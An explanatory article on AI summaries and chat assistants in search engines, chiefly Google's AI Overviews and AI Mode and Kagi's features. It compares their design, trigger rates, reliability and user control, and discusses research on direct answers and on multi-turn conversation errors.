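# AI summaries and chat assistants in search engines: what each is for, how far each can be trusted, and which ones help users

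## What are AI summaries and chat assistants in a search engine?

A web search engine matches a typed query against an index of web pages and returns a results page. For most of the history of search, that page was a ranked list of links with some advertisements. Since 2023, search companies have added AI summaries and chat assistants, which answer the query in prose. Both use large language models, which are AI systems that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it.

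An AI summary is a short AI-written answer that appears on the results page, above or among the links. Google's is called AI Overviews. Kagi, a small subscription search engine, has Quick Answer, and DuckDuckGo, which markets itself as private, has Search Assist. A chat assistant searches the web, answers in prose and takes follow-up questions. Google's is AI Mode and Kagi's is Kagi Assistant. A summary leaves the ordinary links on the page, while a chat assistant replaces the results page with an answer that cites links as references.

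The two also differ in who starts them. Google shows its summaries by default, whereas users have traditionally had to select AI Mode from a tab. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) point out in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that many people who see a summary may not realise that a machine wrote it. Few people, if any, open a chat assistant without knowing that a machine writes the answers.

### From a list of links to a conversation

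Suppose someone types "is it safe to take ibuprofen with a cold remedy?" into a search engine. The answer depends on the remedy, because some already contain ibuprofen or a related painkiller, and a person who takes both can exceed the safe dose without noticing.

With plain links, readers have to open a few pages from health services and pharmacies, notice that they discuss different products, and work out which one applies. The featured snippet, an older Google feature, saves readers a little of this work. Google copies a passage from one page and puts it above the links, often with the key phrase highlighted. The passage is still in the page author's words, and anyone who doubts it can open the page and find the same sentence there.

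An AI summary goes further, because a model writes the text from several pages, and its exact sentences may not appear on any of them. A chat assistant, at the far end of the range, also works out what to search for and keeps track of what the user has already asked. With each step along the range, the software does more of the selecting, comparing and wording that the reader would otherwise do.

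Older search features can still appear alongside newer ones. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) found an AI Overview on 84% of results pages for queries about baby care and pregnancy, and a featured snippet on 32.5%. About a fifth of the pages had both, so a parent could see a quoted answer and an AI-written one to the same question on the same page.

### How an AI summary answers the question

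Google's systems first decide whether to show a summary. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives two conditions: the summary should add something to what the results page already offers, and Google should have high confidence in its quality. Google tries to avoid showing summaries on explicit or dangerous topics. It may also withhold them on breaking news, where facts can quickly become outdated, and on odd or rare queries with little good material on the web, which Google calls "data voids". Google does not publish the thresholds for these decisions.

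The ibuprofen question would probably get a summary. It is a full question of ten words. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries through Google in March and April 2026 and got summaries for 55.5% of queries that began with "is" and 58.1% of queries with six words or more. The question's medical subject matters less than one might expect. Google counts health among its "Your Money or Your Life" topics, for which it describes a higher bar for sources but no general refusal to answer. Only 26.6% of the trending health queries produced a summary, but that sample was small, at 278 queries. The 84% rate for baby care and pregnancy is probably a closer comparison, since those queries were also health questions that people search for at home.

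Next, Google's ranking systems search the index for relevant pages, and a customised version of Gemini, Google's language model, writes the answer from them. In this process, called grounding, the model writes from retrieved pages and cites them, so it does not have to rely on what it learned in training. The technical literature calls the general method retrieval-augmented generation. In Xu and colleagues' data, nearly 30% of the domains cited in the summaries did not appear in the first-page results for the same query, so a reader who checks a summary against those results is partly checking it against different pages.

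Grounding makes the model less likely to invent things, but the model can still misread the pages or combine them badly. In the ibuprofen case, one page might say that a decongestant spray is fine alongside ibuprofen, while another warns against taking ibuprofen with a tablet that already contains it. A summary that merged the two into "yes, usually" would be based on real sources but would still mislead someone taking the tablet.

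The finished summary links to its sources. The median summary in the same audit had eight links, and the median health summary had eleven. Google places the summary above the ordinary results, though sometimes below its own advertisements, and normally shows only the opening lines until the user clicks "Show more". Google says that on many medical and financial queries, the summary also includes advice on when to consult an expert or verify the information. A warning hidden behind "Show more" will reach fewer people than the first sentence does.

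### How a chat assistant answers it

AI Mode searches more widely for the same question. It runs several related searches at once, a technique Google calls "query fan-out". These searches cover different subtopics and draw on sources that include the web, Google's database of facts (the Knowledge Graph) and its shopping listings. For the ibuprofen question, they might cover topics the user didn't type and may not have known to ask about, such as the ingredients of common cold remedies, the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen, its interactions with decongestants, and who should avoid it.

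The model then combines the results into one long answer with links. Google expected the answer and links to differ from those in an AI Overview for the same query, because AI Mode used more advanced models and a different search technique. It also expected AI Mode to answer far more queries. The system is meant to show web results and existing search features instead of writing an answer when confidence is low or when the query suggests that the person may be at risk of self-harm.

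Splitting the question lets the answer cover more. If one sub-search finds that some remedies already contain ibuprofen, the answer can separate those from the rest, which a short summary has little space to do. But the answer is also longer, contains more statements to check, and draws on searches that the user did not choose.

The user can also ask a follow-up question, such as "what if I have high blood pressure?", and the system should treat it as a question about ibuprofen and cold remedies for someone with that condition. On a results page, the user would have to retype the whole query with the condition added. Google's example of a follow-up is a comparison of cats and dogs followed by "Which one lives longer?"

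Google acknowledged at launch that the system may lose track of the context after several follow-ups, or keep applying it after the user has changed the subject. Someone who asks about their own cold and then about a child's cough could get an answer that still assumes the patient is an adult. Google also warned that "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" may get different responses, and noted that ordinary search has the same weakness. Similarly, "is it safe to take" and "is it dangerous to take" could push a medical answer in opposite directions.

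### Dates

Microsoft added a chat assistant to its search engine Bing in early 2023, and Kagi released its first AI features around the same time. Google launched AI Overviews in 2024 and opened AI Mode in March 2025 as an opt-in experiment, at first for paying subscribers. Accounts differ on when AI Mode went global. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) gives 21 August 2025, but in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), put the expansion in October. At its I/O developer conference in May 2026, Google announced a redesigned search box and closer integration between AI Overviews and AI Mode.

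### How often summaries appear

The trigger rate is the share of queries for which an AI summary appears. Published rates for Google range from 13.7% to 97% because each group of researchers used different queries.

Xu and colleagues used the searches trending in the United States each day. Agarwal and Sen observed real users' searches in a randomized field experiment. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) covers more than 200 countries with a curated set of queries. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) combines several collections, including ORCAS, a set of real users' queries. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compares Google with Baidu, China's largest search engine. Two web-analytics companies, Similarweb and Semrush, publish running estimates. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) compared them in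 July.

| Queries | Share with an AI Overview | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Trending queries, US, spring 2026 | 13.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| Questions among those trending queries | 64.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| Real users' searches in a field experiment | about 41% | Agarwal and Sen |
| Similarweb estimate, July 2026 | about 43% | Search Engine Roundtable |
| Semrush estimate, July 2026 | about 48% | Search Engine Roundtable |
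| Real users' queries from ORCAS | 51.5% | *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* |
| Curated set, US, 2025 | 67% | *The Rise of AI Search* |
| English queries in the Baidu comparison | 97.0% | *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* |

The lowest figure, 13.7%, comes from an unusual set of trending searches. More than half were about sport, and only 9.8% of the sport searches brought up a summary. Two-word queries made up about 41% of the set, and only 3.4% of them triggered one. Someone who types the names of two teams wants the score, and Google tends not to show summaries for subjects like live events. The figure is therefore a fair measure of how often summaries appear when people search for news, but not when they search in general.

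Phrasing also has a large effect. In the trending set, 64.7% of questions triggered a summary, compared with 9.5% of other searches, but questions made up less than 8% of the total. Phrasing can't account for the whole gap. At those rates, about 57% of searches would have to be questions to produce an overall figure of 41%, which seems far too many for everyday use. Ordinary non-question searches (a symptom, a recipe, the name of a tax form) must therefore trigger summaries much more often than trending names do. The curated set supports this. In the seven countries that had AI Overviews from 2024, 45% of queries phrased as statements triggered summaries in 2025, compared with 74% of questions and 15% of queries meant to reach a particular website.

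How often a summary appears also depends on what the user searches for. In the benchmark from *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, 94.6% of requests for a simple explanation produced a summary, compared with 17.4% of Amazon shopping queries. The overall rate a study reports therefore depends heavily on its mix of queries.

Trigger rates have also increased over time. On the curated set, the American rate rose from 42% in 2024 to 67% in 2025, and Similarweb's estimate from about 15% to 43%. A trigger rate is therefore hard to interpret without a date and a description of the queries. For ordinary use in 2026, the most defensible estimate is between 40% and a little over 50%, with a higher rate for questions typed out in full.

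### The two features are merging

Much of the research on AI Overviews describes a short, self-contained paragraph, but Google has been moving away from that design. VentureBeat's *Google just redesigned the search box* reported that Google set out at the May 2026 conference to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode in a single search flow. The new box expands as the user types and accepts text, images, files, videos and open browser tabs. In a post that gihyo.jp (2026) reproduced, Robby Stein of Google announced that users everywhere could now go straight from an AI Overview to follow-up questions in AI Mode, on desktop and mobile.

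In August, AI summaries began to look more like the chat assistant. Google started adding AI Mode's custom visual layouts and interactive tools to AI Overviews, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews*. Some summaries also began to open fully expanded, with an "Ask anything" box that leads into AI Mode. Users previously had to click "Show more" to see that box. Kerns (2026), in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, could get the expanded version on a desktop computer by asking for the definition of any term, and often had to scroll to see a single ordinary link. The same searches on a phone still gave the shortened form. Google had not officially announced the change.

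For these queries, the links are still on the page below the summary, but users have to scroll to see them. The old distinction, that a summary sits above the links and a chat assistant replaces them, is therefore only technically true. Whether the user asks a second question is now a clearer way to tell the two apart.

The merger also makes Google's user totals harder to interpret. In June 2026, the company reported more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and more than 1 billion for AI Mode, but did not disclose how far the two groups overlap (EconoTimes, *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*, 2026). Pichai repeated the AI Mode figure in July. Because AI Overviews appear by default, their total measures how many people the feature reaches, but is very weak evidence of how many want it. The AI Mode total used to be better evidence of choice because people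 had to seek the feature out, but a box inside the summary now brings in some who were only running an ordinary search.

Similarweb's data suggest that this route matters. AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of the searches in its October 2026 dataset, and *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) attributes the growth to traffic from the summaries. The average number of prompts per session had more than doubled since January, so at least some of these visitors stay to ask more questions. But 6.8% is a small share for a feature with a billion monthly users, most of whom probably open it occasionally and do most of their searching on the ordinary results page.

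## Why put an AI summary on the results page?

The first argument for an AI summary is that the model only has to condense the retrieved pages into a short paragraph, without keeping track of a conversation. The links are still on the page, so readers can check the summary against them, or scroll past it if they don't want it.

Search companies with very different businesses argue for putting AI summaries on the results page. DuckDuckGo describes its approach to AI as "private, useful, and optional". Google presents AI Overviews as a tool for traditional search tasks and "a different experience than interacting with an LLM-based chatbot". The companies mainly disagree about who decides when a summary appears. Kagi mostly leaves that to the user, while Google decides automatically for everyone.

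### Kagi's three principles

In March 2023, in the blog post that announced its first AI search features, Kagi gave two reasons for caution. Language models can invent facts, so nobody should trust them blindly, and they have no understanding of the physical world, so people should not credit them with human abilities. Kagi drew three principles from this:

1. AI should work in a closed context that is relevant to search. Kagi's example of what this rules out is a therapist inside the search engine.
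2. AI should enhance search without creating or replacing it, which for Kagi meant that AI would be opt-in and on-demand. Kagi compared it to JavaScript, the code that makes web pages interactive: its search still works when a user switches JavaScript off.
3. AI should support people and not replace them.

Kagi argued for the second principle by comparing a well-designed AI tool to an aircraft's autopilot, which returns control to the pilot when it fails and which the pilot can override at any time. Ideally, the tool would also warn users when an answer was doubtful, but Kagi thought language models at the time could not do this. If the software can't flag its likely mistakes, someone else has to judge when it is worth using, and the user knows best how much a mistake would matter. Kagi suggested treating the output like the work of a research intern, who can digest a lot of material but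 whose critical points need double-checking.

Kagi also published a test of its new summary feature and more than a dozen rival systems on 56 hard questions. Kagi's feature answered 43 of them, or 76.8%, and the best rival answered 44. A person with a search engine and no time limit answered all 56. When the systems failed, they gave either no answer or a convincing wrong one. Those models are long obsolete, and Kagi warned that the scoring was difficult, so the percentages don't indicate current accuracy. But the results help explain why the company did not want a summary on every page.

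Today's version works similarly. According to Kagi's *Quick Answer* help page, a user can get a summary by selecting the feature once the results have loaded, pressing the "q" key, or ending the query with a question mark. For example, typing "do more people live in new york or mumbai?" brings up a summary with references, while the same words without the question mark bring up ordinary results. The question mark takes one keystroke, and people already use it when they want an answer. Someone who always punctuates will get summaries without having chosen them, so the feature isn't perfectly opt-in, but users can turn off the automatic trigger in settings.

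Kagi's prices also favoured this design. In 2023 the company counted AI use against each customer's search allowance, at roughly one search for every 1,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes). Automatic summaries would have used that allowance on answers some customers didn't want.

### Google's case for showing summaries by default

Google argues that AI Overviews are most useful for complex questions that used to take several searches. The reader gets the gist quickly, then follows the links for more. A summary shown by default also reaches people who would never have looked for an on-demand feature or learned a shortcut for it.

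Google says that people who use AI Overviews search more, are more satisfied with their results, and visit a wider range of websites. It also says they are more likely to spend longer on sites they reach from pages with AI Overviews. Google gave no figures for these claims. People may search more because search has become more useful or because the first answer didn't settle their question. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen that found no improvement in satisfaction.

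Google's rule is to show a summary only when it adds benefit and confidence is high. This requires software that can tell a good answer from a doubtful one, which Kagi considered out of reach in 2023. The two positions may be compatible, because Google can assess the pages it retrieves as well as the model's output, and an answer is more likely to be right when many reliable pages agree on it than when it comes from a single obscure source. Google keeps its thresholds secret, so outsiders can only infer how the rule works from where summaries appear.

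The kinds of queries that trigger a summary partly fit this purpose. Among the trending queries that Xu and colleagues collected, 84.3% of those beginning with "how" and 73.4% of those beginning with "why" triggered one, compared with 47.9% for "who" and 39.8% for "did". Explanations benefit more from several sources than names and yes-or-no facts do. Similarly, *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* found that summaries were more common for specific requests, such as "How do I clean a pizza stone?", than for broad ones, such as "pizza stone". Only 7.5% of the political queries in Xu and colleagues' collection triggered a summary, which fits Google's stated caution about sensitive topics.

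Other results fit the rule less well. Google says that summaries may not appear for current events, yet on 2 April 2026, when the Artemis II Moon mission launched, the trigger rate in Xu and colleagues' data rose to 32.1%, more than twice the average for the period. Many of those searches may have been background questions about the mission, which a summary could answer safely. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* found that Google showed a summary for at least 90% of the test queries in every topic, including health and shopping, so the rule excludes almost nothing for queries like those.

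AI Overviews have also moved beyond condensing a few pages, the limited task that made the original case for them persuasive. Google's *5 new ways to level up your learning with Search* describes interactive practice quizzes inside AI Overviews, and help with a photographed homework problem that points out where the student may have gone wrong. The summaries also draw on sites outside the first page of results, though this may improve their sources. In Xu and colleagues' audit, the cited domains scored higher on average for credibility than the first-page results (0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1).

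Google, technology journalists and search marketers describe AI Overviews differently. ADM+S Centre's *Google AI Overview framing the future of search* (2026) reports on a Queensland University of Technology analysis of more than 600 English-language articles about the feature from a one-year period. Google wrote about speed, convenience and reduced effort, and played down misinformation and the loss of varied sources. Journalists concentrated on errors, such as a recommendation to put glue on pizza, and on how hard it is to see where answers come from. Search marketers, who help websites rank well, reported falling visibility and discussed how to get AI systems to cite their clients.

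Ordinary users' experiences were largely absent from this coverage. The study examined how people describe AI Overviews, so it can't show whether the summaries help. But it suggests that much of what the public has read about the benefits to users came from the company that provides the feature.

### Which queries suit a summary?

Kagi's question about New York and Mumbai is close to ideal for an AI summary. The answer needs two facts, probably from two pages, and a simple comparison. In 2023, Kagi complained that mainstream search engines still answered the question with a series of links. A summary could wrongly compare a figure for one city's official limits with one that includes the other's suburbs, but if it gives both figures with their sources, the reader can spot the mismatch in seconds.

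Summaries can save more time when the answer is spread over many pages. Another of Kagi's examples was a request for the names of all chief executives in Palo Alto who run search companies with fewer than 50 employees. Kagi estimated that a person with a search engine would need 5 to 15 minutes to find them. But a reader can't tell from a summary's list whether names are missing, and checking it properly means repeating most of the work. The summary is still a good start for someone curious about the local industry, but someone making a mailing list that has to include everyone shouldn't rely on it.

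A summary is little help to someone who types their bank's name to reach its login page. That person wants one link, and a paragraph about the bank only pushes the link down.

Contested questions are also unsuitable for AI summaries. People disagree about whether rent control works, for example, partly because they disagree about what "work" should mean. A short summary has to put one argument first and leave others out, and a reader who sees only the summary can't tell what is missing.

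With high-stakes questions, the problem is the harm a mistake can do. In July 2026, PBS covered a report by Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews media and technology for families. In more than 2,600 test interactions, AI Overviews and AI Mode routinely failed to recognise risky and harmful behaviour, and they answered all the homework assignments that students were supposed to do themselves. Common Sense Media judged the two features an "unacceptable risk" to children. Google challenged that assessment, according to eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026). The headline results cover both features together, so they don't show how much of the problem comes from summaries alone.

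A query doesn't always show how much is at stake. A student writing an essay and a person about to take the tablets might both type "is it safe to take ibuprofen with a cold remedy?" If summaries appear only on request, each of them can decide whether a quick summary is good enough, but a search engine that shows summaries by default has to make one decision for both, usually from the query alone.

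### The dilemma of the direct answer

Martin Potthast, Matthias Hagen and Benno Stein, who study information retrieval, described the main drawback of such answers before AI summaries existed in their present form. *The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021) traces how search engines moved from listing sources to recommending a single source, and then to extracting an answer from it. Users appear to prefer direct answers, but the researchers argue that the drawbacks for users and the people who build search engines are greater than one might expect.

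At a seminar in November 2019, Potthast said that direct answers are fast and convenient but risk errors and a "reduced hypothesis space", meaning the searcher considers fewer possible answers. His talk appears in the proceedings, *Conversational Search*, edited by Anand, Cavedon and colleagues (2020).

The ibuprofen search illustrates the second drawback. On a page of links, a person might see a warning about combined cold tablets in one title and the maximum daily dose in another. Even without opening either page, they learn that the answer depends on the product. Someone who reads only "yes, this is usually safe" doesn't learn that and has no particular reason to look further. Better accuracy would not entirely solve this, because people will probably check answers less if they are nearly always right, and the remaining mistakes will be harder to catch.

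The argument needs some adjustment for AI summaries, which usually cite several sources and can show where they disagree, whereas the direct answers that Potthast and his co-authors described came from one source. A summary that distinguished plain decongestants from combined tablets would give the reader more information than the first link alone. Many searchers also didn't compare sources carefully before, because they opened the first result and stopped there.

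When an AI summary compares sources, the reader sees only the differences the model included. Anand and colleagues report that one of the seminar's working groups considered how search systems influence people by selecting, arranging and phrasing information. A ranked list of links mostly involves selection and arrangement, while an AI summary also gives the system control over the phrasing.

Browsing data from March 2025 are consistent with this concern. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people who encountered an AI Overview were less likely to click on a result and more likely to end their browsing session. Click records can't show whether these people had found what they needed or had accepted an answer they should have compared with others.

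### When is an unchecked summary worth reading?

A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows how the trade-off depends on the stakes. Suppose that reading a summary takes 60 seconds less than opening the pages but raises the chance of a wrong answer by 9 percentage points, from 5% to 14%.

Over 100 searches, the summaries save 100 minutes and cause nine extra mistakes. They are worth reading unchecked only if those nine mistakes cost less than 100 minutes altogether, or about 11 minutes each. In general:

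break-even cost of a mistake = time saved ÷ added risk of error = 60 seconds ÷ 0.09 ≈ 667 seconds

Getting a film's release year wrong in conversation matters much less than losing 11 minutes. Travelling to a government office that has closed is worse, and taking a double dose of a painkiller could do far more harm than any amount of saved time would justify.

The threshold depends a good deal on the assumptions. If the summary saves five minutes, the low end of Kagi's estimate for the Palo Alto search, the threshold rises to about 56 minutes. If it saves one minute but adds only 3 percentage points of risk, the threshold is about 33 minutes. For someone who would otherwise have trusted a bad first result, the summary could even reduce the risk, which would make it the better choice however serious a mistake would be.

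Users can also check part of an answer. Suppose that opening one cited page takes 30 of the 60 seconds saved and catches two-thirds of the extra mistakes. Reading the summary unchecked is the best choice if a mistake would lose the user less than about 8 minutes. Opening one source is best between about 8 and 17 minutes, and skipping the summary to read the pages is best above that.

The added risk is the hardest of these numbers to measure. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims in AI Overviews, but an unsupported claim may still be true, and the figure doesn't measure how often the same readers would have reached a wrong answer from links alone. To make the calculation, people also need to know in advance how much harm a mistake could do. For example, someone who doesn't know that cold remedies can contain ibuprofen may think their question is trivial.

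### Can users ignore a default-on summary?

Kagi's users can avoid Quick Answer by not asking for it. An AI Overview is harder to ignore because it usually sits above the results and people tend to read from the top. When Google launched the feature in May 2024, 9to5Google (2024) noted that it pushed ordinary links down the page, "sometimes entirely out of view". Phones have even less room, and *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* points out that a mobile user may see no sources before clicking "Show more". Users may read the summary's first sentence before deciding that they don't want the summary, and that sentence can affect how they interpret the links below.

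Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* calls the summary a core search feature, like knowledge panels (boxes of facts about a person, place or thing), and states that users can't turn such features off. Those who want only links can select the "Web" filter, but only after running the search, when the summary may already have appeared. The filter also removes other features. The comparison with knowledge panels is imperfect because a model writes the summary's text, and the same help page warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes".

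Google has also explained why searchers can't turn AI Overviews off. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews FAQs Including Why You Can't Disable AI Overviews* includes Google's response, in which the company says it tested the feature extensively through Search Labs, its programme for experiments, to learn where AI helps most. People had to opt in to Search Labs, so their reactions are useful evidence about which queries suit a summary but weak evidence about people who would rather not have one. Website owners now have more control than searchers do. *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google began rolling out a way for sites to opt out of its AI search features in the summer of 2026.

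The dispute intensified when schools tried to remove the summaries. In September 2026, the school districts of New York and Los Angeles announced one-year moratoriums on students' use of generative AI. Google responded in November that it would turn off its Gemini chatbot and its search tools by default for schools and let administrators switch each one back on, but it would not offer search without AI. Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, said that "Search and AI are deeply integrated" and that students at schools that ban AI would lose access to search, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026).

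Los Angeles disabled AI Overviews on school devices anyway, probably with a third-party tool, and Fairfax County in Virginia developed a plug-in that removes them. Both districts removed the visible summary and kept the links, which is what most people who ask for an off switch want. Phillips's statement could still be true of the system as a whole, since Google's search may well depend on AI in ways that users never see.

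Google described its offer to schools as "more choice, not less". Tangermann (2026) rejects this claim in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* because the choice doesn't include search without AI. In the same statement, Google announced that AI Overviews and AI Mode in schools would guide students through problems step by step, "so that students don't get quick answers to schoolwork". Google thus accepts that a quick answer can defeat the purpose of a search. It offers a longer, interactive lesson instead, which is much closer to a chat assistant than to a short summary that a reader can skip.

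## Why add a chat assistant to a search engine, and why do critics object?

The main argument for adding a chat assistant to a search engine is that it can help when a single query isn't enough. People may not know the right words for what they want, and the first answer may change what they need to ask next. A chat assistant can keep applying the requirements a user has already given and ask about any that are missing.

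Researchers worked out the theory before today's assistants existed. Filip Radlinski and Nick Craswell (2017), in *A Theoretical Framework for Conversational Search*, drew on studies of human conversation to propose a small set of properties that together measure how conversational a search system is. Zamani, Trippas and colleagues (2022), in *Conversational Information Seeking*, list five:

- User revealment: the system helps people express what they need, or discover it.
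- System revealment: the system shows people what it can do and what material it searches.
- Mixed initiative: either side can take the lead, so the system can ask questions as well as answer them.
- Memory: the user can refer back to earlier statements.
- Set retrieval: the system considers how useful several items are together, as well as one by one.

Anand and colleagues add that the system should treat a user's earlier statements as true unless the user contradicts them. They also expect a good system to recover from misunderstandings by asking for clarification. Radlinski and Craswell's model is theoretical, so it describes what a conversation could add but doesn't show whether people find better answers with one.

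### Choosing a laptop

Suppose a student needs a laptop for university and works out the requirements along the way.

| What the student knows | With separate searches | With a chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The budget is £800 | Searches for student laptops under £800 and opens three reviews | Makes the same request, and the assistant asks what the course involves |
| The course includes video editing | Searches again, because most of the first reviews no longer apply | Replies "editing video" and gets a new shortlist |
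| The laptop has to travel every day | Adds a weight limit, after finding out what counts as light | Adds "I'll carry it every day" |
| The budget has fallen to £650 | Retypes all the conditions with the new price | Types "make that £650" |

In the last step, the new budget replaces the old one, but the conditions about weight and video editing still apply. The assistant might also suggest a laptop with a small drive plus a cheap external drive. Suggesting them together is set retrieval, because the pair may suit the budget better than any single machine.

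The assistant's question about the course probably helps the student more than the saved typing does. Kostric, Balog and Radlinski (2021), in *Generating Usage-related Questions for Preference Elicitation in Conversational Recommender Systems*, point out that people who want a recommendation may not know which attributes matter, so asking about them directly is of little use. A student who doesn't know how much graphics memory to ask for can still say that the course involves editing video.

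Even a simple query can leave out information needed to choose the right answer. Zamani and colleagues give the example of "hotels in London", which could come from a tourist comparing districts at a desk or from someone standing in heavy rain in central London with a smartwatch. A results page has to be based on a guess about the user's situation, which an assistant can avoid by asking.

Some early evidence suggests that this kind of guidance helps. *Knowledge-based Conversational Search*, a 2019 dissertation, compared a search box with "conversational browsing", in which the system leads people through the categories of a collection. Everyone completed the first task by browsing, but only a third did with the search box. On a harder task, a third succeeded by browsing and one person by searching. Those who found correct answers with the search box had to reword their queries at least five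 times. The study was small, and leading people through categories is quite different from giving them an AI-written answer, so the results support conversation as a way to explore more than they support today's assistants.

Chat assistants can also read more than people can. In *Answer Engines Redefine Search*, in Communications of the ACM, Ryen White of Microsoft Research explains that search engines traditionally show about ten links because of human cognitive limits. A language model could process thousands of documents, and wouldn't need them in order. In principle, an assistant could compare every laptop on sale for the student. But the student can't read that fast, so can check a smaller share of the assistant's work as it reads more.

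### Does chat take the learning out of searching?

The best-known objection is that chat replaces the list of links, so people lose much of what they learn by searching. Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, argue that getting a quick answer is only one purpose of a search. People also search to explore a subject, compare options and find out which criteria matter. Someone buying a mattress, for example, may not know what one should cost. Browsing a shop's website teaches them the usual prices and the differences between products, and they can then search for something specific.

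Shah and Bender also describe a person who asks "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The relevant pages come from government offices, religious and secular charities, and predatory companies. An answer that blends these pages hides the range of sources, which is the drawback Potthast saw in direct answers. It also sounds more final than a list of places to look. If part of the answer is false, the person may follow it to a dead end that is hard to recover from.

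The critics were responding to Google's plans in 2021, which included a research proposal for language models that answer like experts and a demonstration of LaMDA, an early chatbot. Some of their technical criticism is now out of date. They argued that nothing in a language model's design equips it for arithmetic, and that the proposed systems would have no reliable way to connect an answer to the page it cited. Models have since become good at arithmetic, and search assistants now base their answers on pages they retrieve.

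Grounding has also made short factual answers much more accurate. Kagi reported in 2025 that GPT-5 scored 55% without web access on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions with short answers, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much smaller model, scored 83% with Google Search. Kagi's own Research Assistant scored 95.5%. However, Shah and Bender had already accepted that a chatbot could handle simple lookups. They object mainly to using chatbots for searches in which people don't yet know what to look for, which SimpleQA doesn't test because each of its questions has one right answer.

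*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct reply. The study analysed 10,536 ChatGPT messages from 36 American undergraduates over an academic year. When answers failed, the students worked out what had gone wrong, rephrased the question, supplied context or started again. They also checked answers and adjusted how far they trusted the system. The researchers call this skill "repair literacy" and argue that the work of searching has shifted from following documents to refining prompts.

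This is good evidence that chat doesn't make everyone passive, but weaker evidence that people still make comparisons when they use chat. The participants were volunteers who already used ChatGPT, and nobody did the same tasks with a search engine. People also correct only the failures they notice, and a fluent answer that omits the best charity looks sound to the person facing eviction.

A good assistant could avoid some of these failures by asking a clarifying question. Shah and Bender imagine an American who wants the number of a 24-hour advice nurse and doesn't realise that the number depends on their hospital or insurer. A librarian would ask which insurer they have. A results page would at least show the names of different organisations, but a chatbot would probably just give a number. In 2022, Shah and Bender thought that a chatbot would need "science-fiction level advances" to replace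 the librarian. By 2025, ordinary models often asked clarifying questions in tests, but they also often guessed.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. Shah and Bender's ideal search system would carry knowledge from one exchange to the next and use dialogue to understand the user's task. They want either one system that supports many ways of searching or a set of tools with clear ways to move between them. A chat assistant could be one of those tools if users could switch easily between it and the list of results. The student choosing a laptop could browse reviews to learn which differences matter, then ask the assistant to apply them. The objection is much stronger when the search engine steers people into chat before they have seen the range of options.

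### How an early mistake spreads

A chat assistant can also make a mistake early in a conversation and fail to recover. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed over several messages. One instruction was a maths problem asking how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours, but the correct answer is five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

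Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance averaged about 90% when the models received all the information at once and 65% when it came in pieces. Performance dropped even when the information was split across only two messages. The models' best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled. The researchers found that models tended to answer too soon, fill gaps with assumptions and then rely too heavily on their own earlier answers.

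Most of the tasks involved programming, databases or maths, and none involved searching the web. The closest task was summarising about 20 documents with citations. On that task, GPT-4.1's score for coverage and correct attribution fell from 26.5 to 13.3 out of 100, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 31.2 to 24.9. The problem therefore seems to extend to search-like work, though its size varies a lot between models.

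Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept the result but dispute the explanation. In their view, the models can do the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants. Guessing is reasonable for a model whose training rewards helpful answers, and the simulated users didn't correct the wrong guesses. On four of the same tasks, GPT-5.2's score fell from 92.7% to 48.5% when the information came in pieces. It rose to 72.6% when a second model rewrote the conversation as one complete request. Giving a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, a tool for remembering facts raised its score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, so forgetting was probably not the main problem.

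For someone using a chat assistant, the two explanations lead to similar advice. In Laban and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the user gave information gradually, 76.6% when the user also restated everything at the end, and 90.9% when the same pieces were all in the opening message. The earlier conversation apparently still hurt the model's performance after it had all the facts. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) supports this interpretation, because removing the model's earlier replies from the conversation partly restored its performance on maths problems.

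This complicates the case for follow-ups. Retyping a whole query is tedious, but it gives the search engine a complete and up-to-date request, which is what the models handled best. The student with the laptop might get better results by chatting until the requirements are clear, then putting them all into a new conversation.

Some products make this easier. Kagi's *Announcing The Assistant* describes how users can edit an earlier message and continue from there, with the original conversation kept as a separate branch. The student could add the weight limit to the first message, and the new branch would not include the old shortlist of heavy laptops. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, approvingly quoted a similar recommendation that platforms should encourage people to "iterate investigation rather than argue with LLMs".

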